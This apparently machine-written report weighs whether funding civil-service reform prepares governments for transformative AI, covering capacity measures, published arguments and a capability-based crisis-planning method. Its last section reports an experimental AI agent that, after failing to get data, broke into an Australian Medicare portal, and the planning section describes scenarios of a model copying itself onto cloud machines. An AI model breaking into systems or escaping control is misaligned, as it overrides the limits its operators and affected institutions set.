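# Funding Better Government as Preparation for Transformative AI

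## What a funder is deciding, and the terms needed to decide it

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, through staff, money, information, legal authority and working procedures. Some philanthropic funders now treat work on state capacity as preparation for powerful AI, even when the work (faster hiring, simpler procurement, better payment systems) has nothing to do with AI policy.

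Reformers might ask a donor to spend an entire 10 million dollar budget on changing how a national government recruits and promotes its civil servants. Nothing in their work plan concerns AI, but they describe the project as AI preparation because, they argue, a government that hires well and acts quickly will cope better when an AI system causes a crisis. The donor may like the project for ordinary reasons, such as shorter queues and less waste, but the label still matters because it changes what the grant competes with. If the donor funds the project as AI preparation, it competes with testing AI models and planning for AI accidents rather than with other good-government projects, so the donor needs a reason to think it is a better use of the money.

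### State capacity and how people measure it

Scholars have not settled on one definition of state capacity. Rogers and Weller found that policy research largely lacks a clear one, though many studies implicitly mean the ability to implement policy effectively. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, divide state capacity into extractive capacity (raising taxes), coercive capacity (keeping order) and administrative capacity. The Niskanen Center's *Good Data on Good Government* gives nearly the same list, but its third item is the provision of public goods. Civil-service reform is almost entirely about administrative capacity.

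Nobody can observe state capacity directly. Broadstreet's *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy* calls it "latent" because a state does not always use all the capacity it has. Researchers therefore use proxies, and a donor will see four of them in grant applications.

**Meritocratic recruitment.** In *Bureaucracy and Growth*, Evans and Rauch (1999) tested the sociologist Max Weber's idea that economies grow faster where officials are hired on merit and can expect a predictable career. They asked 126 experts about the main economic agencies of 35 developing countries between 1970 and 1990, including what share of senior officials entered by examination, how long they stayed, and how their pay compared with private salaries. The experts described the agencies rather than grading them, which was sensible because people who know that a country has grown fast tend to think well of its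 officials. Evans and Rauch combined ten answers into a "Weberianness Scale", on which Kenya scored 1 and Singapore 13.5.

The score correlated strongly with growth in income per head (0.67), and the link held after they controlled for initial income and schooling. It shrank by more than half when they controlled for the four East Asian "tigers" (Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong) as a group, and it was not robust when they controlled for East Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa together. They call that last test extremely stringent because the three regions hold at least 18 of the 35 countries. That is fair, but some of the result may reflect whatever else the tigers had in common. VoxEU's *Bureaucracy and Development* offers some support, reporting that more meritocratic recruitment within countries went with higher growth after the war.

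The measure's weakness is that it covers procedures, such as examinations and career ladders, rather than performance. Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, points out that a bureaucracy can recruit on merit and still be very bad at getting things done. *On Mechanisms of Meritocratic Recruitment* treats the link between merit recruitment and performance as well established, but the reason for it as an open problem. A donor who pays for a new entrance examination should count it as an input rather than a result.

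**Tax collection**, usually expressed as tax revenue divided by GDP, is the most common measure of state capacity. Analysts use it because a state needs capacity to collect taxes, and the revenue pays for everything else it does. They also look at the mix of taxes, since income and wealth taxes are much harder to collect than taxes on goods. But how much a state collects depends on political choice as well as ability. Fukuyama's example is the United States, which collected far more during the two world wars than it chooses to collect in peacetime. The measure is close to useless for judging a project on hiring in a rich country, because the project could succeed completely without changing the tax ratio.

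The current version of the World Bank's **government effectiveness index** covers perceptions of public services, the civil service, how policy is made and implemented, and the credibility of government decisions (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, 2025). It is one of six indicators, which together draw on 35 sources, including household surveys, surveys of firms and expert assessments. The World Bank publishes scores from 0 to 100 for more than 200 economies.

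The weakness that matters most to a donor is that nobody can trace a change in the score to a particular reform, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Changes large enough to distinguish from noise are also rare. About 65 percent of economies had a higher effectiveness score in 2024 than in 2004, but only around 7 percent improved by a statistically significant margin on a typical indicator. If twenty years of national effort seldom produces a significant change, a grant of 10 million dollars will not. The composite index that Hanson and Sigman built from 21 indicators doesn't help with recent projects either, because the series in Our World in Data's *State Capacity Index* (2023) stops in 2015.

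Fukuyama proposes judging a bureaucracy on both its capacity and its autonomy. **Capacity** means its resources and the professional level of its staff. **Autonomy** means freedom from detailed instruction. An agency has much autonomy when politicians set a few broad goals, and little when they issue many specific or contradictory orders. Too little autonomy makes an agency slow and rule-bound, while too much can make it act like the armed services of imperial Germany and Japan, which took over foreign policy from civilians. The best level lies between these extremes and depends on capacity, so skilled officials should have more freedom and corrupt or incompetent ones less.

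This distinction separates two projects that applicants often sell to donors under one name. Raising the quality of staff is almost always good, but Fukuyama warns that it is hard and cannot be done quickly. Cutting the rules that bind existing staff can be quicker. It would do harm in a weak bureaucracy, but he tentatively places the United States among the countries that need more autonomy. The weakness of his scheme is that nobody has a good measure of autonomy. Experts surveyed about autonomy may each understand it differently, and a count of political appointees captures interference in staffing but misses contradictory orders and excessive rules.

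All these measures work best for comparing whole countries, while grants usually change one agency or one process. Fukuyama wants capacity measured agency by agency, and cites researchers who did so for more than 300 federal agencies in Brazil. A donor should ask applicants for figures at that level, recorded before the project starts, such as the number of days between advertising a technical post and filling it.

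### The AI terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. An AI emergency is an event caused or worsened by AI that requires a government to act within days to months. A large cyber attack carried out with AI is one example. A loss of office jobs over ten years is too slow to count, though it may matter more in the end. AI emergencies can happen well before AI becomes transformative. AI readiness is how well a government could prevent, detect, contain and recover from AI emergencies.

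General capacity is state capacity that serves many purposes, such as a hiring system that fills technical posts in weeks or a payment system that can send money to every household. AI-specific capacity consists of expertise and organisations that exist because of AI, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that assesses AI models. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney says he would like to see another such organisation, a board that investigates AI accidents the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes. Some projects fall between the two categories. Faster security clearances would help the whole government, but the engineers waiting to move from AI companies into public service might gain the most.

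Watney, head of public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that a CAISI able to carry out the American government's AI Action Plan would cost about $84 million a year. The donor's $10 million is a little under an eighth of that. Watney attributes the shortfall to inertia and low political salience, which he thinks good policy advocates can overcome. If he is right, the best AI-specific use of the donor's money may well be advocacy for a larger public budget, which would be much harder for civil-service reform to beat than a direct subsidy would be.

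*Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (Washington Monthly, 2013) reports that several scholars criticised Fukuyama's framework for focusing too much on governments and ignoring private governance. The criticism has some merit for AI. One of Watney's favourite examples of a capable institution is METR, which measures the progress of AI systems and is not part of any government. The donor could therefore also fund organisations outside the state.

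### Three claims that share a slogan

"Better government is AI preparation" can mean at least three things, and people who agree on the slogan may disagree about the grant.

The **bonus claim** is that reform is worth funding regardless of AI, and that AI strengthens the case for it. It needs little evidence about AI, because a reform that improves benefit payments, for example, is worthwhile even if no AI emergency ever comes.

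The **readiness claim** is that AI readiness is the main reason to fund the reform, so without the AI argument the donor would turn the project down or give much less. This is the claim under test. It needs evidence that emergencies will require what general capacity supplies, that the reform will work before they arrive, and that nothing more direct would do better.

The **danger claim** is that reform makes the AI transition more dangerous. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) can be used to support it, though the paper does not say that civil-service reform is harmful. The paper starts from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which liberty depends on a balance of power between state and society. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks, could upset that balance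 by giving the state unprecedented means of surveillance and control, or by empowering private actors until the state can no longer govern. If AI makes control easy, an administration that carries out orders well becomes a greater threat under a bad government. But the risk that the state becomes too weak to govern is an argument for reform.

The measures of capacity don't show whether a government is authoritarian. Fukuyama deliberately leaves democracy out of his definition of governance so that researchers can later study how the two are related, which means an authoritarian regime can count as well governed. He is more interested in what the sociologist Michael Mann called infrastructural power, the state's ability to reach into society and implement decisions throughout its territory.

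A donor can consistently accept both the bonus claim and the danger claim, because better hiring might improve ordinary services and also strengthen a future autocrat. In that case, the donor subtracts the danger from the gain in readiness.

### What "mainly" means

"Mainly for AI reasons" needs a definition that a grant can fail. Expected value supplies one: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. Call the expected value of the ordinary benefits O, the expected value of the added AI readiness R (after subtracting any added danger), and the total expected value of the best AI-specific use of the same money S. A donor can fund a reform mainly for AI readiness if it passes both parts of this test:

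1. AI readiness supplies more than half of the expected value, so R is greater than O.
2. The grant beats the best AI-specific use of the same money, so O + R is greater than S.

Three hypothetical $10 million grants show how the parts work. In each case, the best AI-specific use of the money is worth 100 in arbitrary units.

| Grant | Ordinary benefits (O) | AI readiness (R) | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
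| A | 90 | 60 | 150 | Fails part 1: readiness is 40 percent of the value |
| B | 30 | 50 | 80 | Fails part 2: the AI-specific grant is worth more |
| C | 40 | 80 | 120 | Passes both |

Grant A is the most valuable of the three, and the donor may be right to make it. It is a good-government grant with an added AI benefit, so the donor should compare it with other good-government grants and judge it by its effect on services. Grant B is more worrying because the AI argument is the main argument for it, and a donor who cares about AI has a better use for the money.

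Together, the two parts require R to exceed half of S, because R must exceed O and O + R must exceed S. A reform that yields a tenth as much AI readiness per dollar as the best AI-specific grant therefore cannot pass, however much good it does elsewhere.

Estimating R is the hard part. R is roughly the product of three quantities: the probability that the grant brings about a reform that would not otherwise have happened, the probability that an AI emergency comes after the reform has started to work, and the harm that the better-run government then averts. If each probability is one in five, the donor can count only one twenty-fifth of the harm averted. The second probability depends on the payoff lag, the time between funding a reform and when government performs better because of it. A reform that takes eight years to work cannot help in an emergency three years after the grant.

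### Why the question became practical, and the order in which to answer it

In 2025 and 2026, Coefficient Giving set up a team to strengthen the institutions that will handle the transition to powerful AI, and the Recoding America Fund began backing reform of American government more broadly. Watney reports that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance that AI systems will start improving themselves in a self-reinforcing loop within 12 to 24 months. Many civil-service reforms take longer than that to pass into law.

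The donor with 10 million dollars then has these questions to answer, in this order:

1. What exactly connects better government with AI readiness, and which steps of the argument rest on evidence?
2. What would an AI emergency ask of a government in its first days and months?
3. In past shocks, among them the financial crisis of 2008 and Covid-19, did governments with more general capacity do better?
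4. Would the reform pay off in time, and do digital service units (teams of technologists inside government) offer a faster route?
5. Would the same money do more in a specialist AI body, or in arrangements for bringing in outside experts during a crisis?
6. Could the stronger state help its rulers make themselves hard to remove?
7. How often has philanthropic money changed the way a government works?

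## Set out the argument that better government is AI readiness

The argument that better government is AI preparation rests mainly on six pieces published between 2020 and 2026. Three of them argue for capable government for reasons unrelated to AI emergencies, and other people made that connection later. The other three start from AI but mostly recommend AI-specific work. The claim that preparing for AI calls for general civil-service reform therefore has less support than the number of pieces suggests.

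### The case for capable government, made without AI

The economist Tyler Cowen coined the term "state capacity libertarianism" in Marginal Revolution's *What libertarianism has become and will become* (2020). He argued that markets need a strong state, which can write workable laws for new technologies and deal with problems, such as climate change, that older libertarianism handles badly. He distinguished a strong state from a large one and, like most libertarians, wants smaller government, even in Denmark, which he admires.

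None of Cowen's eleven propositions mentions AI. In one of them, he warns that rapid increases in state capacity can be very dangerous, giving Japan and Germany in earlier times as examples. This should trouble funders who expect powerful AI within a few years, because they are asking for a rapid increase. State capacity libertarianism reached AI policy partly through people who already held the view. In *Three Motivations for "State Capacity Libertarianism"*, Hammond (2020) reported that his views had moved the same way as Cowen's, and he later co-wrote *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*.

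Pahlka and Greenway (2024), in *The How We Need Now*, offer a detailed reform plan for the American federal government. Jennifer Pahlka was deputy chief technology officer under President Obama, and Andrew Greenway helped to found the UK Government Digital Service. They describe a cycle in which critics who distrust an agency demand more procedure and officials shelter behind it. The agency then gets less done, so people trust it even less. Their remedies include:

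- giving managers a proper say in whom they hire, and ending the use of forms on which applicants rate their own skills;
- clearing out outdated rules and reporting duties;
- paying for permanent software teams instead of one enormous project every decade or two;
- testing policies on small groups and changing them before they reach the whole country.

They say little about AI. They don't dwell on its speed because others have said so much about it, and they warn briefly that rules on agencies' own use of AI could become too strict. They argue for reform by pointing to problems such as warships the navy cannot build, delayed visas, fraud and the loss of public trust.

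Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's book *Abundance* (2025) brought a similar complaint to a wider audience. The two journalists argue that American liberals became better at stopping harmful projects than at building the homes, clean energy and railways they want. Their case does not depend on AI emergencies either. Watney, who oversees Coefficient Giving's Abundance and Growth Fund, connects their case to AI. He argues that if AI makes software and analysis cheap, the bottleneck may become physical things such as housing and electricity, and the permits needed to build them. AI might also suggest many new drugs that then wait for slow and expensive clinical trials.

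This is a good reason to expect some reforms to become more valuable as AI improves. But it concerns collecting the benefits of AI, so it supports the bonus claim, and a donor should not count faster drug trials as AI readiness.

### The case that starts from AI

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) ask governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while preparing to regulate it competently if that becomes necessary. They assume that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that the capacity for that oversight takes years to build.

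They conclude that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on keeping their options open. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of wasting the money, a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the cost many times over. That may be sound advice for a treasury, but it is little help to a donor with a fixed budget, because it only compares spending the money with not spending it. Nearly every serious AI project passes that test, and the donor has to choose among the ones that do.

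Most of the measures Winter and Bullock propose are specific to AI, such as reports from AI companies to government, protection for whistleblowers and more testing of AI models. The main overlap with civil-service reform is hiring, which they call the most important factor. They blame outdated hiring processes and government salaries, since companies can pay orders of magnitude more. A general reform could fix the processes but do little to close the pay gap.

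*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, comes closer to arguing that AI is a reason to build general government capacity. Vaintrob worries that the American government is adopting AI so much more slowly than companies that it will lose the ability to oversee them or respond to a crisis. In early 2025, private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to be related to AI, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, leaving civilian agencies far behind.

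The causes Vaintrob gives are familiar from general reform: too few technical staff, convoluted procurement, old computer systems, and little reward for officials who try something new. The remedies therefore overlap heavily with those of Pahlka and Greenway. Vaintrob adds that slow adoption now makes rushed adoption more likely later, when agencies in a crisis may skip testing. But Vaintrob also wants a hedge, such as private or foreign substitutes for key federal functions, in case the federal government becomes largely ineffective. A donor worried about this would spend part of the budget outside the federal government.

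Watney makes the general claim most directly, writing that "the underlying building blocks of institutional capacity are the same" across policy problems. He suggests that a country whose officials respond quickly to new biological and cyber threats is also more likely to run efficient drug trials. He expects AI policy to change in sudden bursts, as American science policy did after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and wants capable people and well-vetted ideas in place beforehand.

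Yet the institutions he proposes are mostly AI-specific. His seven suggestions include independent auditors for AI companies, a reserve of engineers who can get security clearances quickly, and an observatory that would test how dangerous the strongest models can be. None is a general reform of the civil service. The suggestions are only examples, so the omission does not mean that he doubts such reform. But a donor can accept that the building blocks are the same and still fund the AI-specific institutions first.

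### The argument as six premises

None of these writers sets out the readiness claim in full. Put together from their work, it needs six premises.

1. **AI emergencies pass through ordinary agencies.** Even when an AI system causes the harm, much of the response falls to bodies that exist for other reasons. Watney's example of incapacity is a mistake that left a loophole in export controls on semiconductors for months. The Commerce Department enforces those controls, and it is not a specialist AI body. The premise would be false if, in real incidents and realistic exercises, AI companies and specialist bodies did nearly all the work that mattered.

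2. **The abilities needed are shared across problems.** An agency whose payment system fails in a cyber attack needs engineers who can change software quickly, and it needs them on ordinary days too. Pahlka and Greenway offer the example of Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit that coped with a steep rise in claims during the pandemic because its team could change policy in days. Evidence against the premise would be agencies that had become faster and more accurate at routine work but did no better than unreformed ones in an emergency. It would also fail if the crucial shortage were of people who understand advanced AI models, since faster hiring alone may not attract them.

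3. **Because nobody can predict the emergency, general preparation is better than specific preparation.** If a few foreseeable dangers, such as AI-assisted cyber attacks, account for most of the expected harm, preparing for those dangers would do more per dollar and this premise would be wrong. It would also be wrong if specialist AI bodies proved useful in most kinds of AI emergency.

4. **Donors can change capacity.** This fails if grants leave the government working as it would have worked anyway, which is a question for the record of past donors. Pahlka and Greenway call reform a political choice by leaders, and the jobs they give to civil society are supporting ones, such as looking for compromises between interest groups. People who profit from the present rules will also resist. Watney expects the scarce resource to be capable people rather than money.

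5. **The change comes in time.** A reform bill still in committee when the emergency arrives would refute this premise for that grant. Before making the grant, a donor can compare the payoff lag with a range of forecasts for AI.

6. **The government uses the capacity well.** The evidence to look for is cases where more capable governments chose worse responses, or turned their new abilities on their critics. If any of the other premises fails, the donor has wasted money or missed a better use for it. If this one fails, the grant may do harm.

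The premise about general preparation is weakened by an ambiguity in the word "general". Winter and Bullock want measures that work across many possible AI futures, while reformers need measures that work across many areas of government. A laboratory that can test any new AI model would be useful in many AI futures, even though it couldn't help government pay benefits. Uncertainty about AI is therefore at least as good a reason to fund the laboratory as to fund a new promotion system. It would favour the promotion system only if the donor were too uncertain even to expect a shortage of AI expertise.

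Timing raises a similar difficulty. Winter and Bullock point out that recruiting scarce experts, arranging secure testing and designing lawful powers all take years, so governments should start before the danger is obvious. But the longer reform takes, the more likely it is to arrive too late. Pahlka and Greenway expect their new way of working to take more than one Congress and more than one president. Watney notes that the institutions of the nuclear age took 25 years to build, and he thinks AI will allow far less time. He suggests building some technical institutions outside government and attaching them to it later, which is another argument for something other than civil-service reform.

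The argument can be weak even if each of its six premises is plausible. A donor who gave each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would find only about a 26 percent chance that all six are true. This figure is rough because the premises are not independent. A government whose leaders want reform, for instance, is more likely both to finish it quickly and to use it sensibly. A premise can also be partly true, in which case the grant keeps some of its value. If only the premise about general preparation is false, for example, the reform still improves readiness, but the donor probably has a better AI-specific use for the money.

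### Whether governments lack capacity or choose badly

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, disputes the assumption that more state capacity means better results. Writing on Econlib in April 2020, he argued that success depends on a government's priorities as well as its capacity, and that researchers on state capacity ignore priorities. The United States had just passed a $2.2 trillion pandemic relief bill with almost nothing for testing. Caplan argued that a government that can spend that much and shut down much of its economy has plenty of capacity, and that its problem is bad priorities. If he is right, a donor who pays for better administration helps bad decision-makers carry out their decisions more effectively.

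One of Caplan's readers replied that state capacity includes the ability to make intelligent decisions. In *Commentary on State Capacity and State Priorities*, Caplan rightly answered that under such a broad definition, blaming failure on a lack of state capacity means little more than blaming it on bad government. A donor can avoid this problem by defining capacity as the ability to carry out decisions, but then needs separate evidence that the decisions are good.

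Another reader raises a stronger objection to his example. Telling people to stay at home takes little administrative skill, so a government that manages it may still be unable to run mass testing. Caplan settles such disputes by looking at what happens when a government makes a task its absolute priority. A donor could do the same with an exercise in which a minister orders an agency to replace a failed payment system within a week and suspends every competing demand. If the agency succeeds, capacity was not the obstacle, and the money might do more good if spent on better advice for ministers.

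An example from Pahlka and Greenway shows why the exercise would be worth running. When part of the I-95 motorway collapsed in 2023, Pennsylvania's governor invoked emergency powers. Officials completed tasks in days that could normally have taken years, and the road reopened in under two weeks. Pahlka and Greenway take this as a sign that government could work much faster all the time. But the state relied on officials it already had, so the emergency may only have freed them from procedures that normally slow them down. If AI emergencies do the same, reforming government beforehand adds less readiness than it seems to. Reform would still matter for anything officials can't improvise, such as accurate records or software they can safely change.

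### Whether capacity causes success or only accompanies it

Rich, healthy and safe countries tend to have capable governments, but the wealth may have produced the capable government. In an earlier Econlib post (2018), Caplan complained that the research rarely rules this out. Geloso and Salter (2018), in *State Capacity and Economic Development*, explain how the pattern could arise even if state capacity never made anyone rich. A rich society with a weak state attracts predators, and it must either build a strong state or lose its independence. Either way, no rich country with a weak state remains for researchers to observe. They call capacity a "survivability condition" for enjoying prosperity rather than a cause of it. In an article for AIER, a free-market research institute, they add that studies of surviving countries suffer from selection bias.

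*The Importance of Effective States* tries to isolate the effect of state capacity on income by using differences in capacity linked to countries' exposure to wars between 1700 and 1788, which modern incomes cannot have caused. It attributes 57 percent of the differences between countries in income per head to state capacity. The method works only if those wars affect modern income through capacity alone, which is hard to believe. And if Geloso and Salter are right, war also removed many of the weak states that the comparison needs.

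Trung Vu gives a more cautious estimate in work that appears in Marginal Revolution's *State capacity and economic development* (2024). Using data for 1960 to 2022, he finds that a rise of one standard deviation in state capacity (a large step on his index) predicts 6 to 7 percent more income per person, less than half the estimate from conventional methods. Cowen likes the conclusion, but wrote that he is never sure whether such results show more than that good things tend to come together.

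In *Koyama Responds on State Capacity*, Mark Koyama, an economic historian and Caplan's colleague, offers a defence that suits the AI argument better. He accepts that state capacity did not cause growth, but argues that it helps explain why war did not destroy Britain's prosperity, though it had destroyed that of Renaissance Italy and Song China. Geloso and Salter could agree with much of this, since they too think that strong states protect wealth. AI readiness is also about protection, so the dispute about growth matters less here.

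But a state resists invasion with taxes and soldiers, and a civil-service grant doesn't provide either. Nothing in this exchange shows that better hiring protects a country from a technological shock. Watney's observation that good outcomes are correlated has the same weakness as the growth studies. Wealth or public trust might produce both alert cyber officials and efficient drug trials, in which case improving the drug regulator would do nothing for cyber security. A donor needs evidence from particular shocks, preferably from agencies that faced the same shock with different levels of capacity.

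### Whose rules, and whose state

Left-wing critics of abundance argue that concentrated corporate power does more than procedure to keep housing and energy scarce, and that deregulation can strip away protections for workers and the environment. This criticism is weaker against Pahlka and Greenway, who want government to build its own expertise and depend less on outside contractors. Vaintrob wants much the same for AI, partly because an agency without experienced staff cannot judge what AI companies sell it.

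But the critics have a point about particular rules. Pahlka and Greenway would give federal employees fewer ways to contest disciplinary action. Those appeals protect poor performers, but they can also protect an official who refuses an unlawful order. They also fear that public consultation and equity studies will stop agencies from adopting AI. Such studies may delay useful software, or they may catch a system that would wrongly cut off people's benefits. A donor should ask what each rule prevents before paying someone to remove it.

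Some effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, object to strengthening a state before it serves its citizens. They compare this to making an AI system more capable before making sure that its goals match human values. Taken literally, the objection would rule out even improving a public hospital, because no state serves its citizens perfectly. But it does support a more modest conclusion, that donors should ask who will control the new capacity and prefer improvements that a bad government could not easily misuse.

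Winter and Bullock follow roughly that rule. They do not propose wider emergency powers because they worry that governments will use AI powers to entrench themselves. They cite the dispute between the American Department of War and the AI company Anthropic, in which the government seemed to them to be abusing powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish the company for its lawful position in contract negotiations. They prefer measures such as testing AI models, which help a government protect people without giving it much new power to threaten them. General reform is harder to defend this way because a government can use faster hiring and better data systems for whatever it wants to do.

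## List what an AI emergency asks of a government

If an applicant says that AI emergencies call for the same abilities as ordinary administration, a donor can check the claim on paper. The donor can imagine specific emergencies, list what the government would have to do in each, and see how much of the list the proposed reform would improve.

### How to make the list

1. Pick scenarios that differ as much as possible, including at least one in which the project looks useless.
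2. Write out the events in order, and name each thing the government must do with a verb and an object, such as "pay claimants" or "shut down a model". Words like "resilience" are too vague to check.
3. Mark each function as general capacity, AI expertise or legal authority.
4. Ask which functions the grant would improve, and whether the government could have improvised them anyway.

A function depends on general capacity if an ordinary agency would do it the same way had AI played no part. It depends on AI expertise if officials need to understand how AI models behave to do it. It depends on legal authority if officials know what to do and have the staff, but the law doesn't allow them to act. Legal authority is part of state capacity, but it has its own mark because usually only a legislature can grant it. Some functions have two marks.

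*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Somebody has to notice, which takes AI expertise. One agency has to take charge and know whom to consult, which takes general capacity. Somebody has to make the cloud company switch the machines off, which takes legal authority. A better promotion system for civil servants might help the agency in charge, but it would not help anyone notice the model or shut it down.

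### Capability-based planning

Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and harm, then prepare for the worst of them. Mengesha and colleagues think this approach fails for AI because experts disagree widely about what will happen and when. It can fail for familiar threats too. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the government did not plan for the symptomless spread that defined Covid-19. Mengesha and colleagues instead borrow a method from defence planning, which is to ask what a government must be able to do across many possible futures.

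They start with four classes of threat and give each class three axes, each with two poles.

| Class of threat | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Concentrated or diffuse; tangible or intangible harm; with or without AI that improves itself |
| Concentration of power | Intended or unintended; legitimate or illegitimate; AI acts alone or a human approves |
| AI and biology | Intended or unintended; legitimate or illegitimate; concentrated or diffuse |
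| AI and cyber attacks | Intended or unintended; concentrated or diffuse; AI acts alone or a human approves |

Three axes with two poles each give eight combinations per class. The team looked for a scenario to fit each combination and chose the most severe if several fitted. The axes help keep the set of scenarios balanced. When American officials drew up 15 national planning scenarios in the 2000s, 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

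A capability in this framework is a function applied to a target. "Contain × deployment", for example, means cutting off an AI model that is already in service. The team listed 65 such pairs and planned to rate each one against each scenario by asking five questions:

- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable (D): could a generally competent government field it in time without having prepared for it?
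- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it, because nothing could realistically replace it?
- Effectiveness (E), from 1 to 3: would it make a negligible difference, or change the course of the crisis?
- Externalities (X), from 1 to 3: would using it cost only money and effort, or do severe harm, such as damage that lasts for years?

The first three are yes-or-no gates. Raters must also decide when in the scenario the government would use the capability. They pick the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know it should act, and the action could still reach its target. The knowledge requirement matters a lot, because even a perfect power to shut down AI agents is useless to a government that doesn't know an agent has broken in.

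A decision rule then turns the ratings into priorities. Each rule sets conditions, and a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets them. S is the scenario's severity, and 3 means a threat to humanity's existence.

| Rule | Condition | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Help without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | Actions that change the course of the crisis |
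| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | Help that costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | N, E ≥ 2 | Help that nothing else can replace |
| Worst-case | N, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | Irreplaceable help in existential scenarios |

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions scored 0.04, or about one scenario in 28, while containing a deployed model scored 0.32, or about nine in 28. Coordination seems to help a little in almost every scenario, while containment helps a lot in fewer of them. The finding about coordination is weak evidence for a donor, because "institutional mobilisation" is so broad that a rater would struggle to imagine a crisis in which it did not help.

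The deployable gate bears most directly on the readiness claim because it tests whether general competence is enough. Mengesha and colleagues measured the gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could improvise. The gap was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power, against 38 percent for biology and 36 percent for cyber attacks. Existing institutions can partly handle biological and cyber emergencies, but they have far less to offer if people lose control of an AI system or someone uses one to seize power.

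This helps the case for broad reform in some scenarios and hurts it in others. The gate assumes a competent government. A less competent one would gain from reform in emergencies where competence is enough, so the case is strongest for biological and cyber emergencies. Reform alone will not provide capabilities that even a competent government cannot improvise, so somebody has to build those beforehand. Loss of control is harder still because some of those scenarios require 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, with no substitutes, so a government with only 11 of them might still fail.

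These results come from a very small pilot. Team members did the rating themselves and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They call their collection of scenarios "arguably underpowered" and say they hold the rankings lightly. Their choice of scenarios also implicitly weights the capabilities, since a capability scores well if many of the scenarios need it. The method measures only which capabilities governments need, so finding out which ones a particular government already has would take a separate audit.

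The four classes used in the pilot leave out economic shocks, the kind of emergency in which ordinary administration might matter most. A donor who uses the framework should add a class for them.

Mengesha and colleagues would first have a government name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check which officials already have working relationships with AI companies, suppliers and allies. Both steps are inexpensive, and neither requires civil service reform. Australia lacked these preparations when it needed them in 2026.

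### An AI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products and had asked it to research government spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the model broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, which Services Australia runs. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails the government released to parliament.

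| Date | What happened | What the state lacked | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | A secure, up-to-date portal, and monitoring that noticed intruders | General capacity |
| 11 August | OpenAI finds the breach in its own records | A right to hear about it immediately | Legal authority |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox | A contact for urgent warnings that AI companies knew to use | General capacity |
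| 11 September | Staff notice the email, almost 36 hours later | An inbox that somebody watched continuously | General capacity |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and tell the national signals agency | A procedure for checking such warnings over a weekend | General capacity |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | A rule for passing serious warnings upwards | General capacity |
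| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | A way to check the company's account independently | AI expertise and legal authority |

Some accounts date the breach to 19 June and its discovery to 12 August, probably because of the time difference between Australia and the United States.

The delays suggest that government reform would have helped little in this case, although most of the marks are for general capacity, which reformers aim to improve. The prime minister's office heard of the breach 93 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 30 to report it, and the government's slow handling of the email took the other nine. If a reform had cut those nine days to one, the prime minister's office would still have waited 85 days.

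The same reform might have mattered more before June. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as a dated legacy system. The minister responsible has since asked for its data to be moved to the government's better-protected platform. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered it without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Replacing old systems and monitoring them properly is ordinary government work that could have prevented the breach or exposed it much sooner.

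Auditors had already found that between July 2019 and June 2025 the agency processed only 27 percent of confirmed data breaches within the required time, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. This suggests that the slow handling in September was not a one-off. The audit doesn't explain the breach itself, because it covered the privacy of clients' records rather than the security of statistics portals.

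Money for more staff might not have fixed the slow handling either. Services Australia already had a security centre that worked around the clock. The warning arrived early on Thursday, but staff first saw it on Friday afternoon and the agency began checking it only on Monday, after which the centre's analysts worked on the problem overnight. The agency seems to have needed a better procedure for getting an urgent message to people who were already on duty. A specialist AI body also has to be told early to be of much use in the first week of an incident, and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard the news as late as the prime minister's office did.

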